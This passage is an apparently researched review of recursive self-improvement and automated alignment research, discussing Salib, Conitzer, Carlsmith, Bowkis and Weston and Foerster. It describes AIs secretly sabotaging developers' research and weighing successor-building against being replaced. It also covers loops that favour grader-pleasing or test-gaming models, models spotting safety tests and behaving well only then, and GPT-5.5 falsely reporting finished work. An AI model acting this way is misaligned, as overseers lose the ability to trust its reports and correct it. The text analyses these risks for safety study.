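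People have not agreed on when recursive self-improvement should go ahead either. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried to list the conditions. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Such a threshold could depend on who approves changes and what the system can rewrite, without measuring introspection.

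### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

A system that understood itself well enough to improve itself might also see that it had an alignment problem of its own, since its successor might not share its goals. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such a system would usually hold back. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the improved version.
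2. It would probably recognise this danger before it could make the improved version safe.
3. AIs that wanted to avoid self-improvement could work together to prevent it.

Salib concludes that self-improvement is somewhat unlikely even once it is possible. (Words such as "fear" are shorthand here for how the system would act.)

An AI that trains a more capable one faces the same danger that advanced AI is said to pose to people. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, and most goals give it reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Suppose an AI built to make paperclips trains a more capable system. If the new system has a different goal, the two compete for resources. Giving the new system the same goal may not help, because each system's goal might cover only the paperclips it makes itself.

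The old system could give itself and the new one the same reward calculation, but the new one might not learn to pursue that reward. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

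The old system might have learned to value bending metal, while the new one learns to value casting it. The new system would then make more paperclips and still fail by the old one's standard. The old system can't simply copy its goal across, because the goal is encoded somewhere in billions of weights it can't interpret. Having a self-description is therefore not enough to preserve the goal. Omohundro's factory program can refuse to swap paperclips for staples because it can predict what the change would do, but Salib's AI can't predict what goals training will produce, so its safest choice is not to train a successor.

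The second premise depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved system.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses |
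| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without pausing |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the first order by far the most likely, because the harder abilities seem to include the easier ones. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have conflicting ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that knowledge and the ability to do advanced machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that is also aligned. Humans fit this pattern, since most can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

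If alignment were easier than self-improvement, an AI would have no reason to delay improving itself. Salib points out that easier alignment would also be good news for people, who can already improve AI and so should soon be able to align it.

The third premise is meant to rule out an arms race, in which each AI improves itself because it expects the others to. AIs might cooperate better than people do by showing each other their code or by predicting what exact copies of themselves will do. Salib suggests that they might also stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. This offers little reassurance, because an AI that secretly sabotaged its developers' research would already be out of their control.

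### Replies to Salib

An AI could accept improvements that carry little risk to its goals, such as better tools, faster code or temporary copies that delete themselves after a task. Salib accepts that better hardware would be relatively low-risk, but thinks copies might compete with each other and a large enough increase in speed could change a system's goals. An AI could also build its successor from parts it understands. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* suggests that an AI produced by ordinary training might design one that is much easier to understand. The page also predicts that, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

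The AI may also have little to lose by building a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal if it stays as it is, 10 units if it builds a successor that shares the goal, and nothing if the successor does not. It should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If its developers are about to replace it, so that staying as it is would achieve only 0.1 units, a chance above 1% is enough. AI companies often replace their models, so an AI that cared about its goals might take this gamble.

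Caution would also have to be almost universal, because if 99 agents out of 100 declined to build a successor, the other one could still build it. The agents most willing to go ahead might be those with simple goals, since a simple goal could be easier to check for in a successor. And even if an AI learned to align successors with itself, that would not ensure they were aligned with people.

Salib predicted that AI progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Progress at Anthropic has instead roughly doubled in speed while Claude has written most of the company's code. People still decide whether to train the next model, so this does not refute the prediction. But it suggests that recognising the risk from a successor is not enough to make a model hold back. GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might fear another, and later models still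 help to build their successors. To hold back, a model would also need goals of its own that it wanted to protect.

### If self-improvement does not require self-knowledge

Salib's argument does not cover narrow tools that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals. Salib calls these tools a serious danger but does not count them as self-improving. Many of the loops researchers have tested are closer to these tools than to Salib's cautious agent. For instance, when AlphaEvolve proposed a faster kernel for training Gemini, the process did not require a view about what Gemini should become.

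It has also become easy to start such a process. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, gave an AI system one general prompt to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help. When asked to improve the new model, it tried and tested various changes, apparently with some success. The new model was much weaker than the system that trained it, as expected at such a small scale, but the system needed only an instruction to build it and did not have to want a successor.

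If loops like these can accelerate out of control, developers will get no warning from measures of self-awareness. They would have to monitor the loop itself, including how much of the work AI does and how fast capabilities are rising. AISI warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It also notes that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next.

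Safety would then depend heavily on what the tests measure. Selection by a test can produce goals that nobody chose, because different goals can earn the same score. Salib gives human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it produced people who value food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution has not made them put reproduction first.

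Suppose 99% of the candidates in a loop try to do what users want, and pass 90% of their checks. The other 1% try to please the grader. They do the same work but also exploit occasional grading mistakes, so they pass 92%. If each group's share of the next generation is proportional to its pass rate, the ratio of grader-pleasers to the rest grows by about 2.2% per round, and grader-pleasers become the majority after about 210 rounds. A loop that kept only the highest scorers could reach that point much sooner. The average score would rise throughout, and the most common goal would change without any developer or AI system having decided to change it.

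A system without a self-model could hardly plan to deceive its testers, but even if an automated research loop does not need self-knowledge, the systems it produces may have it. Models already recognise many tests, for example. People would control the test, but that helps only if they can test for what they want.

Developers often cannot test alignment directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal states, and then judge how well it predicts behaviour in use.

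Requiring a person to approve each change is not a complete solution either. Conitzer compares that person to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people may find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that recommends an even more capable successor.

### If self-knowledge helps by degrees

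If self-knowledge speeds up research but isn't essential to it, developers have a reason to increase it and will have to deal with its effects on safety. One benefit is that a system could report its own faults. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and these ratings closely tracked their behaviour. This ability grew with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such reports could be a useful extra check, but warn that a deceptive model could falsify them.

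Noticing a fault doesn't always help a model correct it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect hidden changes to their activations, but the models still could not resist the effects. Self-recognition can also bias a model's judgement. Panickssery and colleagues found that the better models were at recognising their own writing, the more they preferred it. A model might therefore judge its successor's work too generously if that work resembled its own.

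Better situational awareness can make a model both safer and harder to test. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, by Weston and Foerster (2025), suggests that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, work because models do not understand what is happening to them. A model that understood its situation better might recognise the trick and refuse, but it might also recognise a safety test and behave well only until the test ended.

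Hypothetical figures illustrate how much depends on what a system does with its self-knowledge. The last column is valid only if the tests and the system's reports catch faults independently.

| System | Faults caught by tests | Faults the system reports | Faults caught either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little self-knowledge | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| More self-knowledge, used to help testers | 80% | 60% | 92% |
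| More self-knowledge, used to pass tests | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Developers may not know whether they have the second system or the third, because a model that reports no faults may have none or may be hiding them. A loop that selects for good test results would tend to favour the third system, so each round could make the tests less reliable for the next.

Developers might try to encourage only the useful kinds of self-knowledge, since predicting its own answers and recognising a test seem to be separate abilities for a model. A laboratory could, for example, train a model to give accurate confidence estimates while making the tests look as much like ordinary use as possible.

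This separation would be hard to maintain in a loop that automates safety research, because designing tests requires knowing how they work. The AI doing the research could also reveal a test by accident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves an evaluation as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the file name. Models can also recognise authorship from subtle clues that a human reviewer would never think to check, so a successor might recognise a test because a similar model wrote it.

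### Automating alignment research

If AI speeds up work on capabilities, people may need AI to speed up work on safety too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for trying very hard to do this, because human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up alone. The goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which Carlsmith calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and it could then help with that task.

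Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear measurement improved.
- In "normal science", they use experiments, predictions and mathematical proofs.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

Much capabilities research tries to raise a measurable score, so it suits a search loop with an external evaluator. Much alignment research is closer to normal science, and some of it is conceptual, so it suits such a loop less well. If search and external evaluation are enough for self-improvement, they may automate capabilities research sooner than alignment research.

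Carlsmith would start with the alignment research that people can check by experiment or proof. AI could do much of this work, including research on how to evaluate the rest. People could then judge conceptual research in two ways. They could examine the research itself with help from other AI systems, although Carlsmith doubts that such help would let an average online worker evaluate new work in string theory. They could also examine the AI that produced it, by studying its internal states and how its behaviour on easily checked tasks carries over to other tasks. Accurate self-reports could help with the second method if the AI is not scheming, that is, secretly working against the people who use it.

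Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even without scheming. They consider a series of agents, each of which helps assess whether the next is safe. Human feedback trains these agents to produce work that looks correct, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not expect, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Current models already misreport their work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished an impossible coding task.

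Even research without individual mistakes can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that would mislead them all, the chance is at least one in 20. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they may be especially likely to share such assumptions.

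Science usually corrects errors over time, but alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-check tasks like these assessments reliably the first time. Researchers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or divide hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither method yet deals well with evidence whose errors are related.

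Better capability self-knowledge would be very useful for alignment, because an agent could say which of its safety conclusions were doubtful. But its confidence would be hardest to check on the questions where checking mattered most. People could correct GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfident forecasts about conjectures because they had the results three weeks later. If an agent claims to be 95% sure that its successor is safe, people may have no comparable record of results to check the claim against until the successor is in use.

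Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research is almost "a contradiction in terms". Creating the AI that takes over the work would be the last alignment research people did, so they would have to get it right without fully understanding the dangers ahead. Carlsmith's proposal does not require a complete handover, because people could keep evaluating the AI's research and step in when they saw a problem. Conitzer doubts that they could do this in a fast-moving loop, since they might not have time to make the judgements or might find them too complex.

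### People and AI improving together

In a paper written at Meta, Weston and Foerster propose keeping people involved by building AI specifically to do research with them, so that both get better at it. They call this co-improvement. People and AI would work together to choose problems, create benchmarks, design experiments, analyse errors, and develop both safety methods and the values that the systems should follow. Developers would measure and train a system's ability to collaborate, as they already do with coding.

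This approach does not need a system that fully understands itself. People and outside tests can find weaknesses that the AI misses, and the AI can check more experiments than people have time to read. Some self-knowledge would still help, because a system that can identify when it is likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion.

In December 2025, Weston and Foerster argued that co-improvement would be faster than full automation as well as safer, because people and AI are good at different things. Since then, progress at Anthropic has sped up while people still set the direction, which is consistent with their view. But Claude Opus 5.5 has outperformed human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments in TasteVal. If people's remaining strengths shrink, a company could move faster by leaving them out, and competition would push it to do so.

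Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. The case for their approach is that people would have more chances to guide the process. How much those chances would help depends on whether people can still catch mistakes in the AI's work.

Researchers could now measure whether human review catches errors that an AI system misses. They could put known errors into a set of safety assessments and compare how many are found by people, by an AI system and by both together. If the two together found no more than the AI alone, human review would be slowing the work down without making it safer. The errors would have to include the unfamiliar kinds that AI systems make, because a test with only human-style mistakes would overstate how well the human reviewers perform.
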